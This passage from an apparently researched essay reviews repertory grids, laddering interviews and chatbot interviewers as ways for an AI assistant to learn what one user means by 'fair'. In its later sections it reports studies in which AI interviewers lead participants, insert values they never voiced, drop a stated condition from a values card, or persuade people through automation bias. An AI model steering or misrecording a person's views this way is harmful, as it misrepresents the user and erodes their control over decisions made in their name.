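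The better argument for using people's own constructs is that they may understand a supplied word differently from the researcher. Yorke asked 29 college lecturers how likely it was that someone with one quality would also have another. For 24 of them, being conscientious had no clear connection with being intelligent or creative. The other five consistently linked it with lacking those qualities, as though it implied a dull and unimaginative person. Averaging the answers would have hidden this difference.

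People's own words can mislead too. One science teacher described some activities as encouraging interest and contrasted this with "drollness". Yorke took "drollness" to mean dry humour, but the teacher meant making science seem like a series of mechanical exercises. Yorke concluded that people's own constructs are generally better than supplied ones, mainly because the conversation that produces them lets the interviewer find out what they mean. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* also recommends people's own constructs for studying individuals, and describes supplied ones as more suitable for finding patterns in large groups.

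Ana's assistant should let her supply all the constructs except "fair" itself. If it suggested "merit-based" versus "egalitarian", she would probably accept the suggestion, and the assistant would learn how she fits into its own scheme.

### Do grids predict what people do?

There is much less evidence about this. Yorke counts a 1967 study of voting as broadly a success. In a 1973 study of a married couple with sexual difficulties, the grids did not reveal a crucial connection with the husband's need for control at work. In a third study, researchers used grids to understand an arsonist who was responding badly to treatment, and found that he saw setting fires as punishment for sinners. That may explain why the treatment was failing, but the researchers worked it out afterwards.

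A grid can be useful for prediction even if its ratings are fairly noisy. In one study, thirty emotionally disturbed boys rated photographs of another boy working on a puzzle, and the test-retest reliability of their ratings was only 0.48. Yet one reviewer singled out the study as one of the few to connect the structure of people's constructs with their real-life behaviour. Noise partly cancels out over a group but not for a single person such as Ana, whose assistant has to get her bonus right.

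Noise also limits how well anyone could predict Ana's ratings. In standard test theory, even a perfect account of someone's settled view can correlate with the ratings they give on one occasion no higher than the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the reliability of Ana's ratings were 0.60, an assistant that understood her perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.77. A score of 0.70 in the prediction test proposed earlier would then be excellent, because it is close to that maximum.

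No study seems to have tested whether a grid predicts how someone will apply a contested word to new cases, which is what an assistant would use it for. Such a study would be easy to run, and I'd put more weight on its result than on another retest of Intensity.

### How long could an assistant trust a stored grid?

None of these studies establishes how long a grid stays reliable. Smith's result suggests that the general pattern, such as the link between "fair" and "rewards results", could still be a sensible starting point a year later. Individual ratings are uncertain even after a few days, so they can't be relied on just because the grid is recent. Yorke thought the evidence was too weak to support any conclusion from a single grid without other information about the person.

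Ana could make her grid more reliable by rating the divisions twice, about a week apart, and having the assistant average the results. If one set of ratings has a reliability of 0.60, the average of two has a reliability of (2 × 0.60) / (1 + 0.60), or 0.75, as long as her view hasn't changed and she isn't just remembering her first answers. The assistant should also keep her explanations with the ratings. A student teacher who had completed several grids for another researcher complained of forgetting what the short labels meant.

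When the next bonus is due, the assistant could draft a division from the stored grid and ask Ana again about the one or two ratings where a change would shift the most money. It should ask sooner if something happens that might change her mind, such as a bad year for sales or a complaint from the employee who was on leave.

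## How does laddering work, and how reliable is it?

Ana's grid links "fair" with "rewards results", but her ratings don't show why results matter to her or what she counts as a result. *Laddering* is an interview technique for finding out both. The interviewer picks one construct, then repeatedly asks "why" to move up to the person's values, or asks how the person would recognise an example of it to move down to concrete cases.

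### Hinkle's "why" questions

Dennis Hinkle devised the upward version for his doctoral thesis in 1965. According to The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Hinkle's theory of construct implications*, he told his supervisor, George Kelly, that Kelly had never made clear what a personal construct was, and Kelly suggested he work it out. Hinkle proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the constructs it implies and the constructs that imply it. If "rewards results" implies "people keep trying" for Ana, Hinkle would call "people keep trying" *superordinate*, meaning it is the more general idea and helps explain the other.

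Hinkle asked participants to compare themselves with two people they knew, until he had ten constructs from each participant. For each construct, he asked which end they would rather have describe them, and why. The reason became a new construct with two ends of its own, so he could ask the same questions again. Interviewers normally continue until the person has no further answer. Ana's ladder might look like this, starting from the bottom row:

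| End Ana prefers | Opposite end |
|---|---|
| I look after people who depend on me | I let them down |
| The firm stays in business | The firm closes |
| People keep trying | People stop trying |
| Rewards results | Ignores results |

The opposite end of a construct shows what the person wants to avoid. The same encyclopaedia's *Laddering* mentions a 1997 study of Yugoslav students in which laddering from "war" against "peace" led Serbs to constructs such as "surviving" against "being slaughtered". An interviewer who recorded only the preferred ends would have missed what these students thought would happen if they didn't fight.

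### Asking downwards

Ana's ladder ends with looking after people, a value that the employee with the lowest sales might share. That employee could reach it by starting from "helps those who need it most". An assistant therefore can't use the top of the ladder to decide how to divide €12,000, because the same value could support a division by sales or by need. The value may explain why Ana cares about rewarding results, but the assistant mainly needs to know which divisions she would call fair.

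Downward laddering, also called *pyramiding*, is more useful for this. Suppose the assistant asks Ana how she would recognise a division that rewards results, and she says pay would depend on sales. It then asks how she would recognise a sale that deserves a reward. She says the employee must have won the client, not taken it over from a predecessor.

That second answer could change everyone's bonus. The three employees brought in 50, 30 and 20 per cent of sales. Suppose 20 of the top seller's 50 percentage points came from a client that a predecessor had won. Without that client, the ratio is 30 to 30 to 20, and the bonuses become €4,500, €4,500 and €3,000 instead of €6,000, €3,600 and €2,400. The assistant would not have learned to make this change from any of the reasons in Ana's upward ladder.

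The upward version also starts by asking what Ana prefers, which isn't always what she means by "fair". Downward questions work whichever end she prefers.

What Ana means by "fair" may also depend on the setting. Hinkle pointed out that "honest" probably means something different when people talk about criminals than when they talk about friends. He suggested looking for the implications that a construct keeps in both settings. An assistant could ask Ana how she would recognise a fair bonus and a fair holiday rota. If she said in both cases that nobody should lose out for having been on parental leave, the assistant could reasonably expect her to apply that to a pay review too. If she mentioned sales only for bonuses, it shouldn't assume that she would give her best salesperson first choice of holidays.

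### From products to values

Market researchers use laddering to find out why people buy things. According to *means-end theory*, which Jonathan Gutman set out in 1982, people choose products whose *attributes* have *consequences* they want, and they want those consequences because of their personal *values*. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) gives the example of a woman who distinguished flavoured crisps from plain ones. Flavoured crisps had a strong taste, so she ate fewer of them, so she didn't get fat and had a better figure, which was good for her self-esteem.

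The researchers then combine many people's ladders by sorting the answers into categories, counting how often one category leads to another, and mapping the more common links. Reynolds and Gutman say that with 50 people and 125 ladders, a map of the links that occur at least four times typically covers up to two thirds of all the links people mentioned.

The finished map can contain a chain that no single person gave. If some people say that a crisp's strong taste makes them eat less, and others say that eating less improves their figure, the map joins the two links. This may suit an advertiser who wants to reach a whole market, but it would give Ana's assistant another population average. The assistant should keep her ladder separate from everyone else's.

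### Do ladders lead to more general constructs?

Both versions assume that each answer to "why" is more general than the one before. Hinkle tested his theory with an *implications grid*, in which the person says, for every pair of constructs, whether a change on one would be likely to cause a change on the other. Fransella (2003) explains in *Implications grid* that the grid has no elements for the person to rate. Hinkle's participants had ten starting constructs and ten from laddering, so a full grid required 20 × 19 = 380 judgements.

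The grid can show whether a ladder's steps fit together. If Ana's ladder is a hierarchy, changing her mind about rewarding results should change her view of people's effort, and changing her mind about effort should change her view of the firm's survival. Changing her mind about rewarding results should then also affect her view of survival. She might accept the first two links but reject the third, because she doesn't believe that one year's bonuses could determine whether the firm survives.

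Hinkle knew that a hierarchy needs all three links but didn't check for them. In *Modeling hierarchical relationships in Hinkle's implications grid data*, Bell, Caputi and Miller (2016) checked the 28 grids from his thesis for them. If laddering leads upwards, the starting constructs should imply more of the laddered constructs than the other way round. They fitted a model that required all three links and found no difference, on average, between the two directions. They concluded that the laddered constructs were not necessarily superordinate to the ones they came from.

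The result comes from only twenty-eight grids and depends partly on modelling choices. It still casts some doubt on the method, because its inventor collected these data to support it.

Part of the trouble may be that "superordinate" has two meanings. The encyclopaedia's *Hierarchical construing* describes a long-running disagreement over whether the more important construct is the one that implies others or the one that others imply. Hinkle chose the second. But if Ana stopped caring whether the firm survived, she might well stop caring about rewarding results too, so a change at the top of her ladder would affect the bottom. We would expect a governing value to behave this way, yet in Hinkle's grid it counts as an implication in the wrong direction.

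The main evidence in favour of laddering comes from interviews with 103 students, reported in *Snakes versus ladders* (Neimeyer, Anderson and Stockton, 2001). Students who started from something more concrete needed more steps to reach a central theme. Students overall took longer to produce the higher constructs, found them harder to put into words and rated them as more important than the lower ones. The higher constructs were more often about purpose and meaning, and the lower ones about attitudes and interests.

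These results fit the theory, but several of them would also appear if people were making up their later answers. Someone who has to invent a reason will hesitate and struggle for words. After being asked "why does that matter?" four times, almost anyone will start talking about the meaning of life, and few people would call that unimportant. The study makes a good case that ladders become more abstract, whereas Bell and colleagues tested whether the lower constructs imply the higher ones. The two studies don't contradict each other, because "the firm stays in business" can be more abstract than "rewards results" without being Ana's reason for holding the latter view.

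Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, argue that interviewers create much of the hierarchy. An interviewer who only asks "why is that important?" gives people no chance to say that two things lead to each other. The researchers first used laddering to interview 20 Dutch students about their choice of employer. They then put the 11 most common reasons in a questionnaire and asked other students about every pair in both directions, for example whether feeling fine leads to personal development and vice versa.

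Many of the 136 students who completed the study said that A led to B and also that B led to A. On average, the odds that a student accepted one direction were about 3.3 times as high if they had accepted the other. Students varied widely, and 36 per cent tended towards one-way links, as the theory predicts. A second study, of employees at a software company, also found more two-way links than expected by chance.

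Both questionnaires left out the lower part of the ladders, however. The first study's questionnaire used the reasons that came up most often as goals, and the second's used the upper half of the map, so it isn't surprising that feeling fine and personal development support each other. The links at the bottom of a ladder may still run in one direction, since a good salary can contribute to self-esteem but self-esteem doesn't make a job offer include a good salary.

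The first study also tested whether a reason's height on the map, or the number of times it came up as a goal in the 20 interviews, showed how important it was to students. Height had almost no correlation with how important students said a reason was (−0.09). The number of times it came up as a goal had a stronger correlation (0.60), though with only 11 reasons this could be chance. Neimeyer and colleagues found that higher constructs were more important, but they compared constructs within individual ladders, while this study compared averages across a group.

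*Indicators of Event Integration in Repertory Grids and Ladders* (Herrán-Alonso, Winter and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers generally accept laddering as a way to reach superordinate constructs, despite some critics. On this evidence, that confidence seems too strong. Laddering elicits ideas that a person connects, and the later ones tend to be more abstract, but the order of the answers is weak evidence of which idea governs the others. If "people keep trying" came up in three of Ana's ladders and "I look after people" only at the top of one, the assistant should probably give more weight to the first.

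The assistant could also ask Ana directly, using another of Hinkle's methods. For each pair of constructs, it would ask which one she would rather keep the same if she had to change on the other. The four constructs in her grid require only six comparisons. She might put results ahead of peace, peace ahead of fixed rules, and fixed rules ahead of results. That circle would show that she had no settled order of priorities, which a single ladder would have hidden.

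### Reasons given on request

People don't always have a reason ready when an interviewer asks for one. In a sample interview from Reynolds and Gutman, someone who likes fizzy wine coolers says the fizz has no benefit and there is no particular reason for liking it. When the interviewer stays silent, the person thinks of "crisp and refreshing", and after more questions describes the drink as a reward for finishing a chore. Reynolds and Gutman record accomplishment as the value at the top of this ladder. The silence may have helped the person notice a real motive, or the person may have answered only to be polite because the interviewer was waiting.

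Another sample interview is harder to defend. The respondent drinks wine coolers at friends' parties "just because they have them". The interviewer asks why the friends serve them, and the respondent says they want to impress people, probably because of their self-esteem. Reynolds and Gutman recommend asking about other people when respondents find it hard to identify their own motives, but here the ladder ends in self-esteem, which was only the respondent's guess about the friends' motive.

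Van Rekom and Wierenga still recommend laddering, partly because it gets people to put into words what they find self-evident, including motives they weren't aware of. But a motive someone has just discovered can sound the same as one they have just invented. Asking about a new case can help to tell them apart. If Ana says that results matter because rewards keep people trying, the assistant could ask about an employee who sold a great deal but retires next week, so a bonus can't make them try harder. If Ana would still give them a full share, encouraging effort isn't her only reason, and she may think that people deserve what they have earned.

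She may also have more than one reason from the start. Rewarding results might keep everyone trying and also stop her best salesperson from leaving. In *Methodological considerations on the means‐end chain analysis revisited*, Kilwinger and van Dam (2021) interviewed 31 banana farmers in Uganda and followed up every reason they gave, so that a ladder could fork. Forked ladders are more faithful to what people think, but they soon become unmanageable. If every answer had two reasons, four rounds of questions would produce 16 separate paths from one construct. Some paths also have no top. Van Rekom and Wierenga cite a study in which self-esteem, confidence and achievement formed a loop.

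A reason that somebody doesn't mention can still be important to them. Kilwinger and van Dam imagine one group of farmers who connect low pesticide use with saving money and better health, and another who mention only money. The second group may care less about health, may not know that pesticides can be harmful, or may be organic farmers who never think about pesticides. If Ana's ladders never mention loyalty, an assistant can't conclude that loyalty is irrelevant to her idea of fairness.

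"Why" questions also become more personal as the interview continues. Reynolds and Gutman report that people may respond with silence, "I don't know" or irritation at the interviewer. They suggest, among other things, that interviewers reveal something personal, "typically fabricated", to put the respondent at ease, though they call this the most dangerous option. *Advanced*, a help page for a laddering program, says that the software stops after two levels because it can't detect when somebody has become uncomfortable.

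### Conversations and forms

In *soft laddering*, people answer in their own words and the interviewer follows the conversation. *Hard laddering* uses a fixed sequence of questions, often on a printed or online form. A common version asks for three attributes of a product, up to three consequences of each attribute, and up to three reasons why each consequence matters. Someone who fills in every space gives 39 answers, which make 27 ladders of the same length.

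*Means-End Chain Theory* (Borgardt, 2020) reviewed 157 papers. About 52 per cent used soft laddering, 19 per cent used hard laddering, 16 per cent combined them and the rest didn't specify. According to the review, soft interviews produce more ladders that reach abstract values, while forms are cheaper, can be anonymous and work with larger samples. Borgardt also describes data from forms as less biased. A form does remove the influence of an interviewer's tone or facial expression, but a form with 27 spaces also pressures people to supply reasons they may not have.

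The two formats can therefore produce different ladders for the same person, so researchers testing whether ladders are hierarchical have to consider which format they used. *A hard look at hard laddering* (Phillips and Reynolds, 2009) compares studies of this question and examines whether some forms of laddering violate the assumptions of the original interview. A fair test would be to use both formats with the same people and check which ladders better predict their later choices.

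Soft laddering is slow. Reynolds and Gutman say a typical interview takes 60 to 75 minutes, including the initial comparisons between products. About three quarters of people produce two or three ladders in that time, and the other quarter can't get beyond one. These are rules of thumb from experienced interviewers asking about consumer goods, and people may have more to say about fairness. Even so, Ana could spend an hour with her assistant and have ladders for only half of the constructs in her small grid.

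The number of steps in a ladder also doesn't show how much a construct matters. Herrán-Alonso and colleagues had 101 students complete ladders of up to six steps in an online survey about the COVID-19 pandemic. Students who produced more steps tended to report better wellbeing and to have made more sense of what had happened to them. The researchers warn about the quality of data from an online survey, but the result suggests that a ladder's length partly reflects the person answering. Ana might give short answers because she is tired or private rather than because she cares little about fairness.

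After the interviews, researchers must decide which answers mean the same thing. Reynolds and Gutman say the key to consistency is having several people code the answers and checking their agreement. Kilwinger and van Dam used two coders who worked separately, then settled their differences in discussion with the team. The study then has one agreed set of categories, but another team might have chosen different ones, and Kilwinger and van Dam call the usual guidelines "notoriously vague". They found that grouping answers such as "dark peel" and "light peel" under "peel colour" changed the results. Counting how many people made a link, instead of how often they made it, also changed the results, and software packages differ in which of these they count.

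Much of this problem disappears when there is only one user. An assistant doesn't have to fit Ana's answers into the same categories as other people's, and if it isn't sure whether "people keep trying" and "people stay motivated" mean the same thing to her, it can ask. But she might give different reasons another time. The assistant could check by repeating one ladder a few weeks later without showing her the original answers.

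### Checking a ladder against ratings

*Consistent laddering*, described in *Conducting Consistent Laddering Interviews Using CLAD* (Korenini, 2012), is meant to catch some of these problems during the interview. The person rates the same elements on every new construct, and a computer program checks whether the ratings on a lower construct predict those on the one above it. If they don't, the interviewer asks downward questions to find out what is missing.

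Suppose Ana says that rewarding results matters because it makes good people stay. Her earlier ratings for "rewards results" were 1 for equal shares, 5 for sales, 3 for hours, 2 for seniority, 1 for need and 4 for the manager's choice. If that were the only thing that made good people stay, her ratings for "good people stay" should be the same. Instead she gives 2, 4, 3, 5, 2 and 2. The program measures the mismatch with this formula, where n is the number of elements and the scale runs from 1 to k:

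error = 100 × (sum of cubed differences)^(1/3) / (n(k − 1)³)^(1/3)

The differences are 1, 1, 0, 3, 1 and 2, and their cubes add up to 38. The largest possible total is 6 × 4³ = 384, so the error is 100 × (38/384)^(1/3), or about 46. Cubing gives most of the weight to large differences. The largest is for seniority, which Ana thinks does little to reward results but a lot to keep good people. The assistant can ask how else a division makes people stay. She might say that it recognises loyalty, a reason that was missing from her ladder. The program would then predict her ratings from both constructs and how important she says each one is.

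Korenini demonstrates the method with a teacher of Slovene who compared four textbooks. Her first four constructs all led to "an efficient way of learning the language", where she stopped because she thought it was obvious why anybody would want that. An ordinary laddering interview would have ended with these five constructs. The program showed a high error, so the interviewer asked a downward question, but the construct this added didn't reduce the error. The program also showed that she had rated the textbooks very differently on the constructs leading to "efficient". This can mean that a label is too broad, so the interviewer asked her to be more specific. She split "efficient" into four narrower ideas, such as learning phrases easily and learning grammar quickly, and could then give further reasons, such as acting independently and socialising. The final interview contained 17 constructs.

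This is only one interview, which the program's author conducted to demonstrate the program, and 17 constructs aren't necessarily more accurate than five. Some of the extra questions didn't help by the program's own measure. The first left one construct's error at 36.47, and a later one raised another's from 29.63 to 30.51. Interviews can also last more than two hours, even on a narrow topic.

The method assumes that people are consistent, although their ratings shift within days. If each of Ana's six ratings were off by only one point, the error would be 25. An assistant would do better to ignore the total and ask her one question about a division with a large gap, such as seniority. Her answer might explain something about the bonus that neither her ladder nor her ratings could explain alone.

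## Can a chatbot conduct these interviews?

Few people would pay a trained interviewer to spend an hour or two finding out how Ana wants to divide €12,000. A chatbot could ask the same questions for almost nothing. Shaw's PEGASUS program ran repertory grid interviews without understanding the answers. Laddering is harder to automate because each question depends on the last answer and the interviewer has to decide when the ladder is finished.

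### Getting people to say more

Before ChatGPT existed, Tim Rietz and Alexander Maedche built Ladderbot, a laddering chatbot that followed a fixed interview structure. *Designing AI-Based Systems for Qualitative Data Collection and Analysis* (Rietz, 2021) compared it with online forms in a study of 256 people in Germany, mostly students. Participants named three smartphone functions they often used and explained why each one mattered. Eighty-five talked to Ladderbot and 171 filled in one of two versions of the form.

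KIT's *New Publication in IJHCS* (2022), an announcement from the researchers' university, reports that users wrote about twice as many answers with Ladderbot as on the forms, and that the answers were about 30 per cent longer. In the thesis, users averaged 29 answers of about eight words each with Ladderbot, against 13 of about six words on the forms. They also took twice as long with Ladderbot, nearly 17 minutes instead of eight.

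Some of this difference may come from how each format let people finish. Both required three reasons for each function. After that, people could leave the rest of the form blank, but Ladderbot kept asking questions unless they typed "stop". People using the form gave an average of 13 answers when the minimum was 12, so many apparently did only what was required.

Most of the extra answers were about practical consequences, not values. Links leading to practical consequences rose from about 9 per person on the forms to 23 in the chatbot interviews, while links leading to values were nearly equal, at 8.3 and 8.7. Rietz concluded that the chatbot reached values less often, but this compared the totals, 1,423 on the forms and 739 in the interviews, and twice as many people used the forms. A market researcher looking for values might be disappointed that doubling the interview time added so few.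 Ana's assistant would gain more, because knowing which sales count would help it more than knowing that she cares about looking after people.

In LadderChat (Hanschmann and colleagues, 2025), a large language model interviewed people about smartwatches. *LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) describes that work as preliminary support for using language models as interviewers. A language model can respond to whatever Ana says, but it can also settle on an interpretation of what she means too early.

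### Knowing when to stop

LadderTeam is a system for turning vague comments on software, such as "this alert is useless", into changes that a developer could make. A person first picks out an ambiguous phrase from the user's comment. A language model then offers the user four possible meanings to choose from, and the interview proceeds in a loop:

1. A language model labels the user's latest answer. In one version, the labels are a feature of the software, an effect of that feature, and a change that the developer should make.
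2. Ordinary program rules check whether the ladder is complete. In the same version, it must contain at least one answer of each kind, with an effect before the change, and be at least three steps deep.
3. A second language model, the judge, scores the latest question and answer and can suggest a different approach.
4. The interviewing model writes the next question, following the judge's suggestion if there is one.
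5. The user answers, and the loop starts again.

The rules can also end an interview that is going in circles.

Aithal and colleagues first tried the system on one human and seven simulated users, then tested it on two scripted respondents, one reluctant and one terse. Each script had a final answer that a good interviewer should reach. If a question was too general, the respondent repeated an unhelpful answer. If the interviewer ignored something new, the respondent went back to an earlier, more dismissive remark. Four language models interviewed both respondents, using three questioning methods on three software problems with three attempts at each combination, for a total of 216 interviews.

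The program's rules counted 214 of these interviews (99.1 per cent) as complete, but only 175 (81.0 per cent) reached the scripted final answer. So at least 39 interviews ended normally without it. In a typical failure, the interviewer mistook an intermediate answer for the final one. The rules couldn't catch this because they relied on a language model's labels. If the model labelled a short reply as the root cause, the ladder counted as complete.

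Asking "why" repeatedly reached the final answer in 72 per cent of interviews, while asking about features, effects and changes reached it in 89 per cent. When GPT-5.5 asked the terse respondent "why" questions, it finished in four turns on average and got a perfect score for efficiency, but still missed the final answer in three of nine interviews.

Ana's ladder could fail in the same way. Its third step reaches something she values, "the firm stays in business", so similar rules might count the ladder as complete at that point. She would not yet have mentioned that her top seller inherited a client, a detail that changes the seller's bonus by €1,500. The researchers had written the answers themselves, so they could see what their interviewers had missed. Ana's answers aren't scripted, so her assistant would need another check, such as predicting what she would say about a new division and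 asking more questions if the prediction was wrong.

However, asking more questions would not always help. With one method, GPT-5.5 reached the reluctant respondent's final answer every time, but the judge marked 28 per cent of its tactics as repeats. A scripted respondent can't get annoyed by repetition, invent a reason to please the interviewer, agree with a leading question or change its mind. It also has an answer from the start, whereas Ana may not have decided how to treat parental leave. The 81 per cent therefore measures how often the models could draw out an existing answer, but not whether they would influence a person who was still deciding.

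### Turning a conversation into a record

An interview is of little use later unless the assistant records what it learned in a form it can apply. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had GPT-4 interview people and summarise each conversation on a "values card", which has a title, a short instruction and a list of things the person pays attention to when making a choice. The paper shows three cards that could all be called honesty. One person watches for gaps in the evidence, another for ways that others could misunderstand them, and a third for whether their words feel true to who they are.

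This is a promising way to record a personal concept. Ana's card for "fair" might list the clients each employee won, the hours they worked and any months they were on leave. Those details would help an assistant more than the word "merit".

The researchers tried the method with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT, such as how to get a ten-year-old to do his homework, and said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If they answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule served, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. The process took a median of 15 minutes. Ninety-seven per cent of participants got a card, and 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process.

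But when a language model considered an existing card equivalent, the program showed participants that card instead of one written for them. In the end there were 85 cards for 500 people. When the researchers later asked participants about these shared cards, 95 per cent said theirs represented them well. Perhaps many of them had the same values, or perhaps people accept a well-written card that is roughly right. Ana might happily accept a card that read "reward people for what they contribute", though it would leave out the inherited client.

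One published interview shows how a confirmed card can still be wrong. The participant, a Christian, received a card saying that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. They agreed, but only for Christians, because they thought it wrong to encourage anyone to follow another religion. The chatbot explained that the card covered only their own values and asked whether they were satisfied. They said no and repeated the objection. When the chatbot explained again, they replied "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and it thanked them for submitting their value. The transcript contains no revised card, although the participant had stated the same condition three times. If Ana said that bonuses should follow sales as long as everyone earns enough to live on, an assistant that worked this way might record only that bonuses should follow sales.

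After interviewing people individually, Klingefjord and colleagues asked them to read stories, written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and to judge whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", meant to guide a single model for everyone. When shown where their own value had ended up in the graph, 89 per cent of participants thought its position was fair. An assistant trained on the graph would follow the values that other people judged wisest, so Ana could still get a division she didn't want.

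Her assistant could use the interview and leave out the graph. It would also have to change the questions, because this chatbot treats a rule as a sign that the person hasn't yet reached the underlying value. "By sales, but without inherited clients" is a rule, and the assistant needs it to calculate the bonuses.

### Convincing accounts and accurate ones

Feeling well represented is weak evidence that an account is accurate, as a later study of AI descriptions of people's values shows. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people in their twenties to chat for about a month with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions were to talk like a curious friend, and did not mention values. The researchers then interviewed participants using the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit, which showed them a map of the topics they had discussed, answers to dilemmas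 that AI had written as if it were the participant, and a 57-question value questionnaire that AI had filled in on their behalf, with reasons. Participants had also completed the questionnaire themselves.

By the end, 13 of the 20 thought that AI could understand human values. But when they compared two charts of their values without knowing the source of either, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and only five preferred the AI's. So at least eight people thought that AI could understand human values even though they judged that its chart described them less well.

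On a six-point scale, the AI gave the same answer as the participant 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. If both had answered at random, with every number equally likely, they would have agreed exactly 16.7 per cent of the time and come within one point 44.4 per cent of the time. The AI did better than chance, but this doesn't show how much it learned about each person. Most people say they care more about kindness than power, so an AI could do fairly well by giving everyone the typical answers.

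The participants' own answers weren't perfect either. One admitted misreading some questions, and another thought that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale. So when the AI and a participant disagreed, the AI wasn't necessarily wrong.

The AI's explanations could also change people's minds for bad reasons. One participant had rated living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI gave it 2 and explained, on his behalf, that he didn't think about this. The subject had just never come up in his chats with Day, but after reading the explanation he began to agree with it. Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's judgement. Another participant laughed when the AI cited his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy. That reason was easy to reject, but a more plausible one for the same score might have persuaded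 him.

People may also recognise themselves in text that would suit almost anyone. Participants rated how much the AI's answers to personal questions sounded like them, from 1 to 6. Answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, but answers based on randomly chosen values still averaged 3.70, and some participants said these were general enough to fit any set of values. The ratings also didn't separate style from opinion, so an answer could score well by copying someone's way of writing even if it got their opinion wrong. Ana would probably agree if an assistant told her, in her own style, that she rewards effort but cares about her staff, even though most employers would probably say the same of themselves.

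Ana should therefore rate some new divisions herself before she reads the assistant's account of her. She can then compare the account with ratings that its explanations could not have influenced.

### Can the questions create the answer?

Psychologists have found that people often work out a preference when asked for it, and that how they are asked affects the result. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people chose between two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many chose the first but put a higher price on the second. People seem to pay more attention to the size of the prize when naming a price, and to give more weight to the chance of winning when choosing. Ana's idea of fairness might similarly depend on whether the assistant asks her to rate divisions or to fill in amounts in euros.

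The effect should be largest where Ana has no settled view. Suppose the employee who was on parental leave for half the year brought in 20 per cent of sales. The assistant could ask, "Should we scale up their sales so that they don't lose out for having a child?" or "Should we pay everyone for what they actually sold?" Ana might say yes to either. The employee gets €4,000 if she agrees to the first and €2,400 if she agrees to the second. The assistant would then record her answer as part of her concept, whichever question it had asked.

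Asking her to confirm the record would not reliably reveal the problem. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people how far they agreed with statements about moral issues, then used a trick form to reverse the meaning of two of the statements. When asked to explain their answers, more than two thirds of people accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

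The chatbots in this section had many chances to introduce ideas that participants had not expressed. In the interview about religious beliefs, the chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made the participant more confident and more aligned with their values, and they said yes to both in almost the same words. The card also mentioned feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which the participant had never brought up. Ladderbot asked people how better communication made them feel. The link between communication and feeling good was common enough to appear on the map of the chatbot interviews, but not on the map of the forms. Rietz suggests that people filling in the forms may not have thought about their feelings.

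LadderTeam's opening question has a similar weakness, because a language model writes the four meanings that users choose from. If the model asked Ana whether "fair" meant equal, earned, according to need or according to a fixed rule, she would choose "earned" and might never mention hours. A model is likely to suggest the senses most common in its training data, so an interview intended to find a user's own meaning could end up recording the common one.

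Human interviewers lead people too. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2025), a small study, researchers randomly assigned university students to be interviewed about politics by an AI or a human. They concluded that AI interviewing could produce data of comparable quality. But both groups were asked questions from the same questionnaire, so any influence from its wording would have affected both.

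An AI interviewer's influence could still matter more, because so many people might talk to the same one. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) presents a platform on which a single language model can interview thousands of people. If a thousand human interviewers each have their own habits, some of their effects will cancel out, whereas one model's habits could shift everyone's answers in the same direction.

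Researchers could measure this by varying the questions and testing which version's answers best predict people's judgements of new cases. Some studies already vary the questions. *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues, 2023) compared two chatbots that used language models with one that asked fixed questions, in a study of 399 people. Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of follow-up question in surveys. Asking participants to judge a few unfamiliar cases at the end of studies like these would show whether a richer interview also gives a more accurate picture of the person.

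A view that Ana forms during an interview can still be her own. Klingefjord and colleagues report that their participants came away with a better idea of what mattered to them. The interview may have uncovered their values or helped to form them. If Ana decides while talking to the assistant that nobody should lose out for taking leave, and later applies this to holidays and pay reviews without prompting, the assistant has good reason to rely on it. But it should record which ideas she raised and which it suggested. Before a suggested idea changes anyone's bonus, the assistant could ask her about it again in neutral words.

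A repertory grid gives the assistant fewer chances to steer the user's answers, if she names the constructs herself. An ordinary program can choose the comparisons and do the arithmetic. The language model would be most useful for asking what her labels mean and suggesting new divisions when two of her constructs look too similar.

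## Can an assistant learn a person's usage from examples, and when should it ask?

Ana may not want an hour-long interview about bonuses, but she gives her assistant evidence of what she means by "fair" whenever she accepts or rejects a draft or corrects a figure. The assistant could infer her meaning from a few such judgements and ask questions only where it is still unsure. This will work only if her judgements of some cases predict her judgements of others better than other people's judgements would.

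### Which values does a post express?

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,079 people in the United States and 5,211 posts from the social network X. Each person read 30 posts and rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each expressed 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and humility. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone thought it expressed concern for others and nobody thought it expressed tradition, but people disagreed about humility. Some read it as a reminder to be humble about how much one can tell by looking at a stranger.

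For each post, the researchers compared how two people ranked the 19 values. The correlation between their rankings averaged only 0.201, even though everyone had practised on sample posts and passed a short test. This measure overstates how much people disagree. If two people each see a faint trace of a different value in a post, they agree that the other 17 are absent but still get a correlation slightly below zero. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging how much people disagree.

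| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| One other person | 0.201 |
| Average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| Shared model | 0.294 |
| Personalized model | 0.334 |

The researchers made the shared model by further training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the average ratings for 600 posts on which people largely agreed. The shared model predicted an individual's ratings about as well as the average rating from eight or more other people did.

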